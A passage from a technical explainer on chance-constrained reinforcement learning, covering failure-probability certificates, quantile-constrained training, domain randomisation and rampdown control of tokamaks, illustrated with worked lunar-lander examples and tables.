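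*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) studies this problem, known as a chance-constrained Markov decision process. For the lander, the only cost could be the undiscounted touchdown speed, with $d = 2.0$ and $\delta = 0.01$. Policy A satisfies this constraint and policy B does not, which could not be shown using the bounds from averages and tails. Lu and Yi give each limit its own permitted failure probability. A joint requirement on all the lander's limits instead needs a single cost, which a run incurs when it first breaks any of them.

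### Remembering what a run has already spent

Many limits apply to a running total, such as heat absorbed or time spent overloaded, rather than to a single moment, as a touchdown limit does. Suppose the lander's engine fails the second time it overheats. The descent has three stages, and the policy chooses a fast or slow speed for each. A fast stage saves 10 kg of fuel but has a 10% chance of overheating the engine, while a slow stage saves no fuel and never overheats it. The requirement permits a failure probability of up to 1%.

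| Policy | Average fuel saved | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast in every stage | 30 kg | 2.8% |
| Fast in the first two stages only | 20 kg | 1.0% |
| Fast until the engine overheats, then slow | 27.1 kg | 0% |
| Fast in stages 1 and 2, and in stage 3 only if the engine has never overheated | 28.1 kg | 1.0% |

A policy that does not know whether the engine has overheated can save at most 20 kg within the requirement. Slowing down after the first overheating saves 7.1 kg more and removes the risk. The last policy descends fast in stage 2 even if the engine overheated in stage 1, which destroys the engine in 10% of 10% of runs, the permitted 1%.

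Only a second overheating breaks the limit, so the policy needs an extra input that records whether the lander has already overheated. The lander's height and speed do not provide this information. A cap on the average cost does not require the extra input, because each overheating adds the same amount to the average whether or not another came before it.

### Averaging and randomising policies

Averaging two acceptable policies can produce an unacceptable one. In the example, a policy that descends fast in stages 1 and 2 fails in 1% of runs, and so does one that descends fast in stages 2 and 3. A policy halfway between them always descends fast in stage 2 and does so with probability one half in each of stages 1 and 3. It overheats the engine as often as the other two, 0.2 times per run on average, but it fails in 1.2% of runs because it descends fast in all three stages a quarter of the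 time.

A set is convex if averaging any two members gives another member. The policies that satisfy a chance constraint generally do not form a convex set, so a search can stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists elsewhere. If the constraint instead caps average cost and the transition probabilities are known, the best policy is the solution of a linear program, which computers can solve reliably even when it is large.

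Lu and Yi prove that finding the best deterministic policy under a discounted chance constraint is NP-hard, even if every command has a single known outcome. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in its size. Their proof converts the knapsack problem, in which one chooses the most valuable set of items whose total weight fits a capacity, into a policy problem. At each step of a run, the policy takes or skips one item. Taking it earns a reward and adds a cost, and the limit $d$ is the capacity.

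Randomising can help if the policy does it at the right moment. Suppose the requirement permits a failure probability of only 0.5%. A deterministic policy cannot use this allowance, because even the least risky option for taking a chance in the example, descending fast once after an overheating, fails in at least 0.9% of runs. The best deterministic policy therefore saves 27.1 kg. A policy that tosses a coin in stage 2 after an overheating, and descends fast only on heads, saves 27.6 kg and fails in exactly 0.5% of runs.

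Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) call this a flipping-based policy in *Flipping-Based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. They prove that some optimal policy has this form, tossing a biased coin in each state to choose between two candidate commands. Both the candidates and the bias depend on the state. Whoever approves the lander may still object, as they might to a random choice between policies for each flight, because if the coin lands heads, the lander faces a 10% risk that it could have avoided.

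### Adding the remaining budget to the state

The standard way to give a policy the memory it needs is to add the remaining budget $b$ to the state. Let $q(s,b,h)$ be the probability that a run exceeds its limit, given that it is in state $s$ at step $h$ with budget $b$ left. Then

$$q(s,b,h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, q(s',\; b - c,\; h+1) \,\big]$$

where $c$ is the cost of the current step and $s'$ is the next state. At the end of a run, $q$ is 1 if the budget is negative and 0 otherwise. This is a Bellman recursion, which calculates each value from the values one step later. For the engine, the budget is the number of overheatings it can still survive.

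| Failure probability from | Always fast, 1 left | Always fast, 0 left | Last policy, 1 left | Last policy, 0 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of descent | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Start of stage 3 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Start of stage 2 | 1% | 19% | 0% | 10% |
| Start of stage 1 | 2.8% | – | 1% | – |

Each row follows from the one above it. At the start of stage 2 with nothing left, the always-fast policy has a 10% chance of failing immediately. Otherwise it enters stage 3 and faces another 10% risk, so its total failure probability is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$. From the start of the descent, its failure probability is $0.9 \times 1\% + 0.1 \times 19\% = 2.8\%$.

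In the enlarged state space, the failure probability is the average of a cost that equals 1 when the budget first runs out. This turns the chance constraint into an average-cost constraint, so existing algorithms apply. If the transition probabilities are known and the policy may randomise, a linear program can again find the best policy. But the number of states grows with the number of budget levels, and estimates of the failure probability from sampled runs are as noisy as estimates of any pass-or-fail score.

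Farhi's R2L (October 2025) uses the same idea for rewards. It extends the state with the return that a run still needs to reach a threshold, and maximises the probability of reaching that threshold. The learned values are then success probabilities instead of expected returns. Farhi adapts Q-learning, which estimates the value of each command in each state, and its neural-network version Dueling Double DQN. If the return is discounted, the method must also divide the return still needed by $\gamma$ after each step, because later rewards count for less.

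Suppose Farhi's traveller with a deadline must choose between a road that always takes 10 minutes and one that takes 6 minutes with 80% probability and 16 minutes otherwise, for an average of 8. With 12 minutes left, the traveller will certainly arrive on time by the first road, but has only an 80% chance by the second. With 7 minutes left, the traveller will certainly be late by the first road, so should take the second. A policy that knows only the traveller's location cannot make both choices, because they depend on the time left.

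R2L maximises a probability instead of capping one, so it ignores fuel use, which is also a drawback of training only on the pass rate. A traveller with 5 minutes left would also have no reason to hurry, because every road scores zero.

### Bellman distributional certificates

The engine table treats the 10% chance of overheating as known. In practice, engineers must estimate such probabilities, and a policy chosen from the estimates may fail more often than predicted. In September 2026, Lu and Yi proposed calculating an upper bound on the failure probability of every candidate policy from one shared set of samples. They call this bound a Bellman distributional certificate.

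They first make the budget finite and the run short enough to calculate. Their constraint covers an endless run with discounted costs between 0 and 1, so the costs after a sufficiently late step $H$ cannot add up to more than a small allowance $\alpha$. They subtract $\alpha$ from the limit and divide the rest into units of width $\eta$:

$$H = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(1/((1-\gamma)\alpha)\big)}{1-\gamma} \right\rceil, \qquad b_0 = \left\lfloor \frac{d-\alpha}{\eta} \right\rfloor, \qquad w_h = \left\lceil \frac{\gamma^h c}{\eta} \right\rceil$$

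Here $b_0$ is the starting budget, rounded down, and $w_h$ is the number of units that a cost $c$ uses at step $h$, rounded up. The power-grid test sets $\gamma = 0.85$, $d = 0.30$, $\alpha = 0.005$ and $\eta = 0.0015$. These values give 48 steps and a budget of 196 units. A cost of 0.1 uses 67 units at the start and 14 units ten steps later.

Both roundings are conservative, so any run that exceeds the real limit also exhausts the rounded budget, and the failure probability computed from the rounded values is never too low. It can be too high, because each of up to 48 charges may be almost one unit too large. In the power-grid test, a run with a total cost as low as about 0.223 could count as a failure, although the limit is 0.30. A finer grid reduces this overestimate but makes the table larger.

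Lu and Yi next estimate the transition probabilities, assuming a simulator that can start from any state and command. They draw $n$ next states for each state-command pair and record how often each one occurs. They then build a confidence set around these frequencies, containing all the probability distributions that remain plausible given the samples. The set includes distributions that give positive probability to next states that never occurred in the samples, which matters when the missing outcome is a rare failure.

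The recursion then uses the worst distribution in the confidence set at every step:

$$\bar q(s,b,h) = \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{C}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\; \bar q(s',\; b - w_h,\; h+1)$$

$\mathcal{C}_{s,a}$ is the confidence set for the command $a$ that the policy gives in state $s$. As long as every set contains the true probabilities, $\bar q$ is at least the true failure probability. Suppose we estimate from samples that the engine has a 10% chance of overheating, but the confidence set extends to 12%. The bound for the policy that gambles once after an overheating is then $12\% \times 12\% = 1.44\%$, which exceeds the permitted 1%. The bound for the policy that always slows down after an overheating is zero, regardless of how uncertain the estimate is.

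The confidence sets describe the system rather than any particular policy, so the same sets apply to every policy, step and budget level. Lu and Yi's bounds therefore hold for all policies at once with a stated confidence, including a policy picked after looking at the data. This prevents the common error of selecting a policy that passed by luck. If engineers tested 145 policies that all narrowly missed the requirement, and each had a 5% chance of passing, about seven would pass, and the one with the highest return might be among them. If no candidate has a low enough bound, Lu and Yi's method returns "unresolved" instead of a policy.

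### The cost of a small margin

Lu and Yi compare the returned policy with the best candidate whose rounded failure probability is at least $\rho$ below the permitted value. With high confidence, the returned policy satisfies the real constraint, and its return is at most $\varepsilon$ lower than that candidate's, apart from any shortfall in the planning step. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is

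$$\frac{N_s N_a}{\varepsilon^2 (1-\gamma)^3} + \frac{N_s N_a}{\rho^2 (1-\gamma)}$$

where $N_s$ and $N_a$ are the numbers of states and commands. The first term pays for an accurate estimate of the return, and the second for an accurate estimate of the failure probability. Halving $\rho$ quadruples the second term. For a 1% requirement, a margin of 0.005 restricts the comparison to policies that fail in at most 0.5% of runs. A margin of 0.001 admits policies that fail in up to 0.9% of runs, but makes this term 25 times larger.

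Lu and Yi also prove that no method can avoid this growth in general. They construct problems in which each state has one safe command that looks almost like the others, so the learner must tell apart two nearly equal probabilities. The number of samples needed grows as one over the square of the difference. In these problems, however, even the safest policy fails in about 22% of runs. The proof therefore leaves open whether a 1% failure limit requires as many samples, since outcomes vary much less from run to run when failures are rare.

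The guarantee also requires that each command in a given state can lead to only a limited number of next states, that engineers fix the list of candidate policies before sampling, and that a planning program can find a nearly optimal certified policy on the list. The NP-hardness result shows that this search can be slow.

### A battery on a 14-bus power grid

Lu and Yi placed a simulated 48 MWh battery at one node of the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard model of a transmission grid. The state consisted of the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand, with 176 possible combinations. Five commands charged or discharged the battery at different rates or left it idle. The reward was a normalised operating benefit, and the cost measured the overload on the most heavily loaded line. The constraint allowed at most a 15% chance that the discounted total overload exceeded 0.30.

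The certificates were compared with a method that capped the average cost. By Markov's inequality, an average of at most $0.15 \times 0.30 = 0.045$ guarantees the same bound on the failure probability. Both methods chose from 145 simple battery policies, and the average-cost method could also pick one of several policies at random at the start of each run. The comparison used 60 independent trials for each sample size.

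| Samples per state and command | Certificates | Average-cost cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No policy | No policy |
| 1,500 | 59 of 60 trials, return 4.45213 | No policy |
| 5,000 | All trials, return 4.46376 | No policy |
| 20,000 | All trials | All trials, mean return 4.45271 |
| 1,000,000 | Not tested | All trials, mean return 4.45489 |
| Known probabilities | 4.46376 | 4.45525 |

With known probabilities, constraining the failure probability directly raised the return by 0.0085, or about 0.2%. Lu and Yi rescaled the reward to lie between 0 and 1, so this does not amount to a 0.2% saving in operating cost. The methods differed more in how much data they needed. With the certificates, nearly every trial produced a policy from 1,500 samples per state and command, while the average-cost method needed more than 10,000. All 599 certified policies met the rounded constraint under the true probabilities.

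The certificates also worked with far less data than the theory requires. For the test's 48 steps and margin of 0.0035, the proof's sufficient condition would require roughly ten billion samples per state and command, but 5,000 were enough to find the best policy in every trial. A certificate calculated for a particular problem can be much tighter than a guarantee that must cover the worst case.

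A second, invented problem showed a larger gain. It had eight decision states, each with a safe command and a riskier one that earned more. The constraint allowed a 13% chance that the discounted cost would exceed 0.50, and entering a single bad state added a cost of 1 before discounting. With eight million samples per state and command, the certificates achieved a mean return of 4.39954, 12.6% above the 3.90793 from the average-cost cap. The best possible return among the listed policies was 4.40376.

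The average-cost cap did worse here because it also counted how far a failure exceeded the limit. An early visit to the bad state had a cost of nearly 1, about twice the limit, so the cap of 0.065 allowed only about half as many early failures as the requirement did. In general, the benefit of directly constraining the probability depends on how loosely the average cost bounds it in a given problem.

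### Requirements with no end time

A battery or a satellite may operate for years without a natural end to a run, so a requirement that it never cross a limit can be impossible to meet. If every step carries at least a 0.001% chance of failure, the chance of avoiding failure is at most about 37% after 100,000 steps and approaches zero as the run continues. Engineers can instead apply the requirement over a fixed period, such as a year, or give later failures less weight.

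Discounting keeps the total cost finite, but it can leave late failures uncounted. In the eight-state problem, $\gamma$ was 0.95 and the cost limit was 0.50. A visit to the bad state counted as a failure at step 13, when its discounted cost was 0.513, but not at step 14, when the cost was 0.488. Most runs in that problem finished their decisions early, but on a long-running machine most failures could go uncounted.

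With $\gamma = 0.999$, the visit would count up to step 692. But $1-\gamma$ would be 50 times smaller, so in the sample formula the failure-probability term would grow 50-fold and the return term 125,000-fold. Lowering the limit also extends the period covered, but requires a finer budget grid.

### Testing the candidate on fresh runs

Lu and Yi also give a version for policies that learn from sampled runs without estimating transition probabilities. The policy is random and takes the rounded budget and the current step as inputs. Training raises the return and penalises any failure probability above $\delta - 2\rho$. It uses the pass-or-fail gradient and a correction that reuses earlier gradient estimates to reduce noise.

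After training, the program draws one of the policies from the training history at random and tests it on new runs. It accepts the policy if the measured failure rate plus $\rho/2$ is at most $\delta$, and otherwise returns "unresolved". For $m$ constraints and a confidence of $1-\zeta$, the number of test runs per constraint is

$$M = \left\lceil \frac{2 \ln(2m/\zeta)}{\rho^2} \right\rceil$$

With one constraint, $\rho = 0.005$ and 95% confidence, this comes to about 295,000 runs. If the lander's permitted failure probability is 1%, the program accepts a candidate that fails in at most 0.75% of those runs. The program would almost certainly leave policy A unresolved, even though it meets the requirement. The formula holds for any failure probability, and a binomial test that accounts for how rare failures are needs far fewer runs.

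The test runs must be new because training has already adapted the policy to the old ones. Repeated attempts also weaken the result. If engineers retrain after every "unresolved" and test ten unacceptable candidates at 95% confidence each, the chance of accepting at least one could be as high as 40%. To keep 95% confidence overall, they could test each candidate at 99.5%, which would raise the number of runs from 295,000 to about 479,000.

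Lu and Yi tried this version on the eight-state problem, using a policy with only eight adjustable numbers. Training took 250,000 updates and 168 million runs. The randomly drawn policy had a return of 4.29506 and a true failure probability of 12.60%, above the training target of 12.3% but below the permitted 13%. In 602,267 fresh runs it failed 12.62% of the time. Adding 0.175 percentage points gave 12.79%, still below 13%, so the program accepted the policy.

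The trained policy's return was lower than that of the best deterministic policy, 4.40376. A separate numerical search found a randomised policy with a return of 4.50970, 2.4% above the best deterministic policy, at a failure probability of 13%. Training is not guaranteed to find such a policy, only one that is, on average, close to a point where small changes bring no improvement within the constraint.

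### Training against a quantile

The lander's failure probability is at most 1% exactly when the 99th percentile of its touchdown speed is at or below the limit. The percentile also shows whether landings just over the limit are getting gentler, which a pass-or-fail score does not. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) used this equivalence to train neural-network policies with a method called QCPO.

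The difficulty is that the policy gradient applies to averages, and the percentile of a total is not the sum of the percentiles of its parts. Jung and colleagues therefore look for an extra cost that makes the average total approximately equal to the percentile. If $q$ is the percentile of the future cost from a given state, the extra cost of command $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\tilde c(s,a) = \big(\mu(s,a) - 1\big)\,\big[\, c(s,a) + \gamma\, q(s') \,\big]$$

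The weight $\mu$ averages 1 over the policy's commands. It exceeds 1 for commands that are more likely than average to lead to a total exactly at the percentile. Training thus weights borderline runs most heavily, since shifting their totals moves the percentile.

QCPO trains one network to predict several percentiles of the future cost, then fits a Weibull distribution to the four highest to describe the tail. A Weibull tail can fall quickly or slowly depending on the distribution's parameters. QCPO then updates the policy with PPO and adjusts a multiplier according to whether the percentile exceeds the limit.

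Jung and colleagues tested QCPO on three simulated navigation tasks with a cost limit of 15 and permitted failure probabilities of 10% and 20%. Over ten training runs, the average failure rate stayed close to each target. PPO with a cap on average cost failed in about 35% of runs. WCSAC, a CVaR method that assumes normally distributed costs, met the targets only on the simplest task, where it earned a lower return than QCPO for the same target because it used fewer of the permitted failures.

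These results do not extend to a 99% requirement. Each failure rate was measured over the latest 100 runs, so its standard error is 3 percentage points when the failure probability is 10%. With a target of 1%, 100 runs would contain only about one failure. Also, when the target is a maximum, a policy whose failure rate is even slightly above it does not meet the requirement.

The theory behind QCPO assumes that each command leads to a single next state, so all randomness comes from the policy. A lander in gusts violates this assumption, as do two of the three test tasks, which place each new goal at random. QCPO still worked on both tasks, although the proof does not cover them.

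*Constrained Cross-Entropy Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wen and Topcu, 2018) describes an earlier method that doesn't use gradients. It draws a batch of complete policies at random, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them. If too few policies satisfy the constraint, the best are those that come closest to satisfying it. Otherwise, they are the policies with the highest returns among those that satisfy it. The method can easily handle a pass-or-fail cost, but each policy needs its own runs. Estimating failure probabilities near 1% to within a tenth of their value for 100 policies would take about a million runs per batch.

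### Correcting a planned trajectory

A policy does not have to learn the whole task. In June 2026, Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, combined conventional trajectory planning with a learned correction. A standard optimiser first calculates a trajectory and its commands $u^{\text{nom}}_k$ for a spacecraft without disturbances. The applied command at decision point $k$ is then

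$$u_k = u^{\text{nom}}_k + \Delta u_k + K_k\,(x_k - \bar x_k)$$

The policy chooses a fixed adjustment $\Delta u_k$ to the commands and a matrix of gains $K_k$. The gains determine how strongly the spacecraft reacts when its actual state $x_k$ differs from the reference state $\bar x_k$, which the program recalculates from the adjusted commands. Training therefore starts with a workable trajectory, and engineers can inspect the corrections as ordinary linear feedback.

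To apply a chance constraint, Chaudhary and colleagues simulate a batch of runs with random starting errors and disturbances. They calculate how far each run is from a limit, sort the results and penalise the policy if the relevant percentile violates the limit. With 1,000 runs and a permitted failure probability of 1%, this percentile is the 990th value. The method needs a program that can sample the disturbances, but not a formula for their distribution. Separate penalties limit the spread of the final states.

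They applied the method to an Earth–Mars transfer with several engine burns and to a rocket landing with air drag and a limit on the approach slope. For the transfer, they compared it with an existing robust optimiser under normally distributed errors, then tested it under uniformly distributed errors and with disturbances absent from training. They report that the method's fuel use in the upper tail was competitive and that it preserved the required probabilities, but describe the guarantees as empirical rather than analytic.

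A percentile estimated from a batch is uncertain. With 1,000 runs, a policy passes the 1% check if no more than ten fail, so a policy with a true failure probability of 1.5% would pass about 12% of the time. Training also favours policies that happen to do well on the sampled batches. The method constrains each limit separately. To be sure of a 99% pass rate across four limits, engineers would have to cap the failure probability at 0.25% for each, which allows only two failures per limit in a batch of 1,000 runs.

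The policy also receives only the mean and spread of the batch, the planned command, and the time remaining. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unable to distinguish two sets of disturbances that match in these respects but have different tails. The percentile penalty can discourage a bad result in training, but it does not give the policy information about the tails in flight.

### Guarantees for neural policies

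The proofs for Bellman distributional certificates apply to problems small enough to list every state. Even a coarse model of the lander, with 100 heights, 50 speeds, 20 fuel levels and 20 tilt angles, has two million states. With ten throttle settings and 5,000 samples for each combination of state and setting, computing the certificates would take 100 billion simulated steps, before adding wind or sideways motion. The confidence sets would also cover only sampling error, not the error from replacing continuous motion with a grid.

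For QCPO and the spacecraft method, the evidence that a trained policy meets its failure probability comes from simulated runs. The test on fresh runs can turn such evidence into a proved bound on the failure probability, with a stated confidence. This works even for a neural network, because the test does not depend on how the policy works or how it was trained. It requires only independent runs under the stated conditions. The training constraint affects how likely the policy is to pass the test and how much fuel it uses.

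## Choosing the conditions a policy is trained on

Testing a policy on fresh runs bounds its failure probability only for the conditions engineers sample in those runs. Similarly, a policy learns only from the conditions it encounters in training. Engineers must therefore decide which winds, masses and sensor errors the simulator produces, and how often. Depending on that choice, a policy can have a high overall pass rate but a very low one in particular conditions.

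### Failures concentrated in one condition

Suppose 2% of the lander's descents happen in strong wind, 40% of those end in a hard landing, and all the rest succeed. The failure probability is $0.02 \times 0.40 = 0.8\%$, so the pass rate is 99.2% and the policy meets its 99% requirement. But in strong wind, it lands safely only 60% of the time.

A chance constraint does not distinguish this policy from one that fails in 0.8% of landings whatever the weather. The lander's operators should, because if they can wait for calmer air, they can avoid all of this policy's failures, but waiting would not reduce the other policy's failure rate.

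### Chance and ignorance

Wind varies randomly from one descent to the next, which statisticians call aleatory uncertainty. The lander's mass before fuelling is fixed, but engineers may not know it exactly, which is called epistemic uncertainty. A simulator can draw either kind of quantity at random, but the resulting percentages mean different things.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the lander is heavier than specified in its drawings. At the specified mass it fails in 0.1% of landings, and if it is too heavy it fails in 9%. A simulation that draws the mass afresh for every run gives a failure probability of 0.99%, just inside the requirement. But the real lander has one fixed mass, so its failure probability is either 0.1% or 9%, and there is a 10% chance that it violates the requirement. Over ten landings, the heavy lander has a 61% chance of at least one hard landing. More simulated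 runs would not reduce the 10% chance that the lander is too heavy, but weighing it would show whether it is.

*Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Verification* gives the same warning about rockets. Some assembled vehicles turn out "sluggish" (heavy and slow) and others "sporty" (light and fast). If a simulation pools these differences with flight uncertainties, a value that covers 99.865% of the pooled runs won't cover that share of a sluggish vehicle's flights, and its success rate might be much lower. The NASA paper recommends building a separate model of each extreme vehicle, designing a trajectory for it, and randomising only what will still be unknown on the day of the flight. It treats launch months the same way, because a sluggish vehicle must still carry its payload in the coldest month, and the structure of a sporty one must survive the summer,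 when its solid rocket motor burns fastest.

This separation also gives each percentage a clear meaning. The first is the chance that a vehicle assembled from random parts can fly the mission, the second is the share of days with suitable wind and temperature, and the third is the chance of reaching orbit after launch. According to the paper, the third should be the highest, because the launch can no longer be called off at that point.

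Separate models multiply the number of simulations, so the paper leaves some fixed but unknown quantities in the random draw, such as the coefficient for how the air pitches the vehicle up or down. The paper groups these quantities together because the flight control must cope with any combination of their values, but it also advises testing them one at a time to find any that affect the vehicle especially strongly.

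According to *Characterizing Epistemic Uncertainty for Launch Vehicle Designs*, standard Monte Carlo methods significantly underestimate epistemic uncertainty in launch vehicle models. Treating a shared error as several independent ones can cause this kind of underestimate. Suppose a vehicle has four engines, and the thrust of each is uncertain by 2%. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total thrust is uncertain by 1%. If all four thrust measurements come from the same miscalibrated test stand, the errors don't cancel, and the total is uncertain by 2%.

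### Separate requirements, worst cases and extra sampling

Engineers who want the lander to cope better with strong wind can change the requirement, the training objective or the mix of training runs. Suppose they have three policies to choose from, and strong wind again occurs in 2% of descents.

| Policy | Pass rate in ordinary wind | Pass rate in strong wind | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
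| Calm-weather | 100% | 60% | 99.2% |
| Balanced | 99.3% | 88% | 99.1% |
| Strong-wind | 99.0% | 95% | 98.9% |

Training on the overall pass rate selects the calm-weather policy. If the specification also requires a pass rate of at least 85% in strong wind, only the balanced policy qualifies. Engineers can add this requirement to training as another constraint with its own multiplier. They could also require a 99% pass rate in every condition, which would guarantee 99% overall regardless of how often each condition occurred. None of the three policies would meet that requirement, and perhaps no policy could.

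Each requirement needs enough runs of its own, and a batch of 120 random runs would include only two or three with strong wind. Engineers also have to know which conditions to separate, because a policy that fails whenever the wind comes from the left could still meet a requirement for strong wind in general.

Worst-case training instead maximises the lowest pass rate in any condition $c$:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_c \; P_\pi(\text{pass} \mid c)$$

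This selects the strong-wind policy, which fails the overall requirement. The method needs no estimate of how often each condition occurs, so it suits a quantity such as the lander's true mass, which has one value and no frequency. But the result depends heavily on the most extreme condition on the list. If the list includes a wind in which nothing could land, the lowest pass rate is zero for every policy and can't be used to choose between them in training.

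The third option is to simulate strong wind more often than it occurs, say in half of the runs. Without correction, the three policies score 80%, 93.7% and 97%, so training selects the strong-wind policy, as it does when using the worst case. To recover the real pass rate, the program multiplies each run's result by the ratio of the condition's real frequency to its frequency in training. This weight is $0.02/0.5 = 0.04$ for a run in strong wind and $0.98/0.5 = 1.96$ for any other. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

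With these weights, the expected score is again the true overall pass rate, so training again favors the calm-weather policy. Reweighting therefore doesn't make the policy any better in strong wind, but it does reduce the number of runs needed to study failures. Estimating the calm-weather policy's failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 12,400 ordinary runs, but only 400 if half of them have strong wind.

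How many runs reweighting saves depends on how well we know where the failures are. If 0.1% of landings in ordinary wind also failed, each of those failures would count 49 times as much as a failure in strong wind. The reweighted estimate would then take about 2,700 runs, compared with 11,000 for ordinary sampling.

### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, engineers give the simulator a range or distribution for each uncertain quantity. At the start of each run, the simulator draws a new mass, engine lag, sensor bias and wind pattern, and the policy must fly the resulting lander without being told these values. Training maximises the average reward across runs, so the ranges determine which of the required conditions the policy trains on. If the requirement covers wind up to 15 m/s but the simulator stops at 10 m/s, the policy gets no practice in winds between 10 and 15 m/s.

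A small calculation shows what goes wrong when a range is too narrow or too wide. Suppose the lander descends to the Moon at a steady 10 m/s and then brakes at full throttle. With speed $v$, thrust $F$, mass $m$ and gravity $g$, it must start to brake at a height of at least

$$h = \frac{v^2}{2\,(F/m - g)}$$

A 1,000 kg lander with 2,700 N of thrust, falling at 10 m/s in lunar gravity of 1.62 m/s², must start braking at full throttle at least 46 m above the ground to stop in time. Braking late saves fuel, so a policy trained only on 1,000 kg landers learns to wait until 46 m. Under the same policy, a 1,020 kg lander hits the ground at 2.2 m/s and a 1,050 kg lander at 3.5 m/s. The policy's inputs would show that the lander was slowing too little, but the policy could not correct this because the lander would already be at full throttle.

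Training on heavier landers makes the policy brake earlier, which burns more fuel. The last column compares the fuel a 1,000 kg lander burns below the height shown with the fuel it would burn by braking as late as possible. The comparison assumes that the policy can't determine the lander's mass and that the lander slows at a constant rate from that height.

| Heaviest lander in training | Height at which braking must start | Extra fuel for a 1,000 kg lander |
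|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kg | 46 m | – |
| 1,100 kg | 60 m | 8% |
| 1,500 kg | 278 m | 60% |
| 1,700 kg | No height is enough | – |

The engine cannot hold up a lander heavier than 1,667 kg. Runs with heavier landers always fail, so they add noise to training without helping the policy learn anything useful.

A policy with a memory can avoid some of this performance loss. If it receives recent speeds and throttle settings as well as the current speed, it can brake briefly, estimate the vehicle's mass from how quickly it slows, and adjust. It still has to start braking early enough to leave time in case the vehicle is heavy.

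Drawing a new mass for each run also treats an unknown mass as if it varied randomly, so the average over training runs has the same defect as the pooled simulation. Training may produce a policy that saves fuel on most landers by failing more often on the heaviest ones. Engineers can detect this by recording the pass rate separately for each part of the mass range.

In *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*, Raz, Nolan and colleagues trained a policy to choose the angle of attack of a high-speed aircraft in an emergency descent. They recommend including known variations in training as far as possible, such as the difference between the angle the policy commands and the one the flight control system delivers. But they caution that training converges less well as the number of variations grows. They add that a policy trained this way still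 needs to be stress-tested.

### A library of rampdowns for SPARC

Fusion researchers have applied domain randomisation to the rampdown of a tokamak, which nobody can yet simulate accurately. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold a ring of hot plasma that carries a large electric current. The rampdown is the phase in which operators reduce the current and the heating to end a run, called a pulse or shot. If they do it badly, they can suddenly lose control of the plasma. This is called a disruption, and in a large machine it can cause costly damage.

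In *Active Disruption Avoidance and Trajectory Design for Tokamak Ramp-downs*, Wang, So and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to lower the plasma current in SPARC, an upcoming tokamak, from 8.7 million amperes to below 2 million while keeping eight quantities within limits. They worked entirely in simulation. They first trained a fast model on 336 rampdowns from a slower simulator, RAPTOR. They then trained the policy on the fast model, drawing seven physical parameters at random. One parameter set how well the plasma holds its heat, from 0.8 to 1.0 times the value given by the standard formula. The policy received the limits as inputs, so operators could change them without retraining it.

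One suggestion for an expensive machine such as a tokamak is to use the policy to prepare a library of command sequences in advance. A program runs the policy in simulation under many physical conditions and limit settings, and saves the commands from each run. People can then check each sequence and test it in more accurate simulators before programming it into the tokamak. This is much easier than checking a neural network's response to every possible situation.

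However, a fixed sequence cannot respond to surprises. Wang and colleagues also optimised one sequence directly over the randomised physics and tested it in RAPTOR. Near the end, it significantly exceeded the limit on internal inductance, a measure of how strongly the current concentrates at the centre of the plasma. The policy, which could react during the run, exceeded that limit only slightly. With stricter limits, the policy also had difficulty keeping the plasma's energy from changing too fast. Larger penalties did not help, and they suspected that in some cases no policy could have met the limit.

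### Learning from 311 pulses at TCV

The next step was a real machine. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025) aimed to end pulses safely on TCV, in Switzerland, at high plasma pressure and near the density limit. Small changes in conditions can have large effects there. The team cites experiments at the Joint European Torus in which a 15% increase in current raised the share of pulses that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%.

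A dynamics model was trained on 311 pulses, of which only five, all with incomplete rampdowns, came from the high-performance regime. The model calculates the change in the plasma's energy from heating, radiation and heat loss. Neural networks estimate the parts that physicists cannot easily calculate, and one of them can adjust the estimated heat loss rate only within a set range. This structure lets the model learn from little data. On 131 other pulses, its errors for most key quantities were no more than tens of percent, even near the worst 5%. It could simulate about 10,000 rampdowns per second.

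The goal was to reduce the current to 40,000 amperes and the stored energy to 500 joules as fast as possible. Users set limits on four quantities that tend to accompany instability. The values are for the last four shots.

| Quantity | What it measures | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction | Density relative to an approximate maximum for the current | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Inverse safety factor | How tightly the magnetic field twists near the plasma's edge | 0.313 | 0.5 |
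| Vertical growth rate | How fast an upward or downward drift grows | 750 per second | – |
| Poloidal beta | Plasma pressure relative to the magnetic pressure from the plasma current | 1.75 | – |

At every step before the goal, the reward subtracted 5 points for time, plus points proportional to the remaining current and energy. The penalty for breaking a limit had a weight of 1,000 for soft limits and 50,000 for hard limits. It applied only if the probability of breaking that limit exceeded 5%, because avoiding the limits in every scenario would probably make the rampdown slow and overcautious. This is a chance constraint written as a penalty. The 5% threshold applied separately to each limit at each step, so the chance of breaking some limit during a whole rampdown could exceed 5%.

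Each simulated rampdown drew its own starting state and its own errors in the physics. For the 140,000-ampere pulses, the draws included these:

| Quantity | Variation in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting current | Mean 140,000 A, standard deviation 2,500 A | Past control errors |
| Heating by the plasma current | Standard deviation 10% | Model's prediction errors |
| Radiated power | Standard deviation 50% | Model's prediction errors |
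| Time for which the plasma holds its energy | Standard deviation 7.5% | Model's prediction errors |
| Heating level at which the plasma leaves its high-confinement state | Mean 1.15 times the model's estimate, standard deviation 0.15 | Researchers' judgement |

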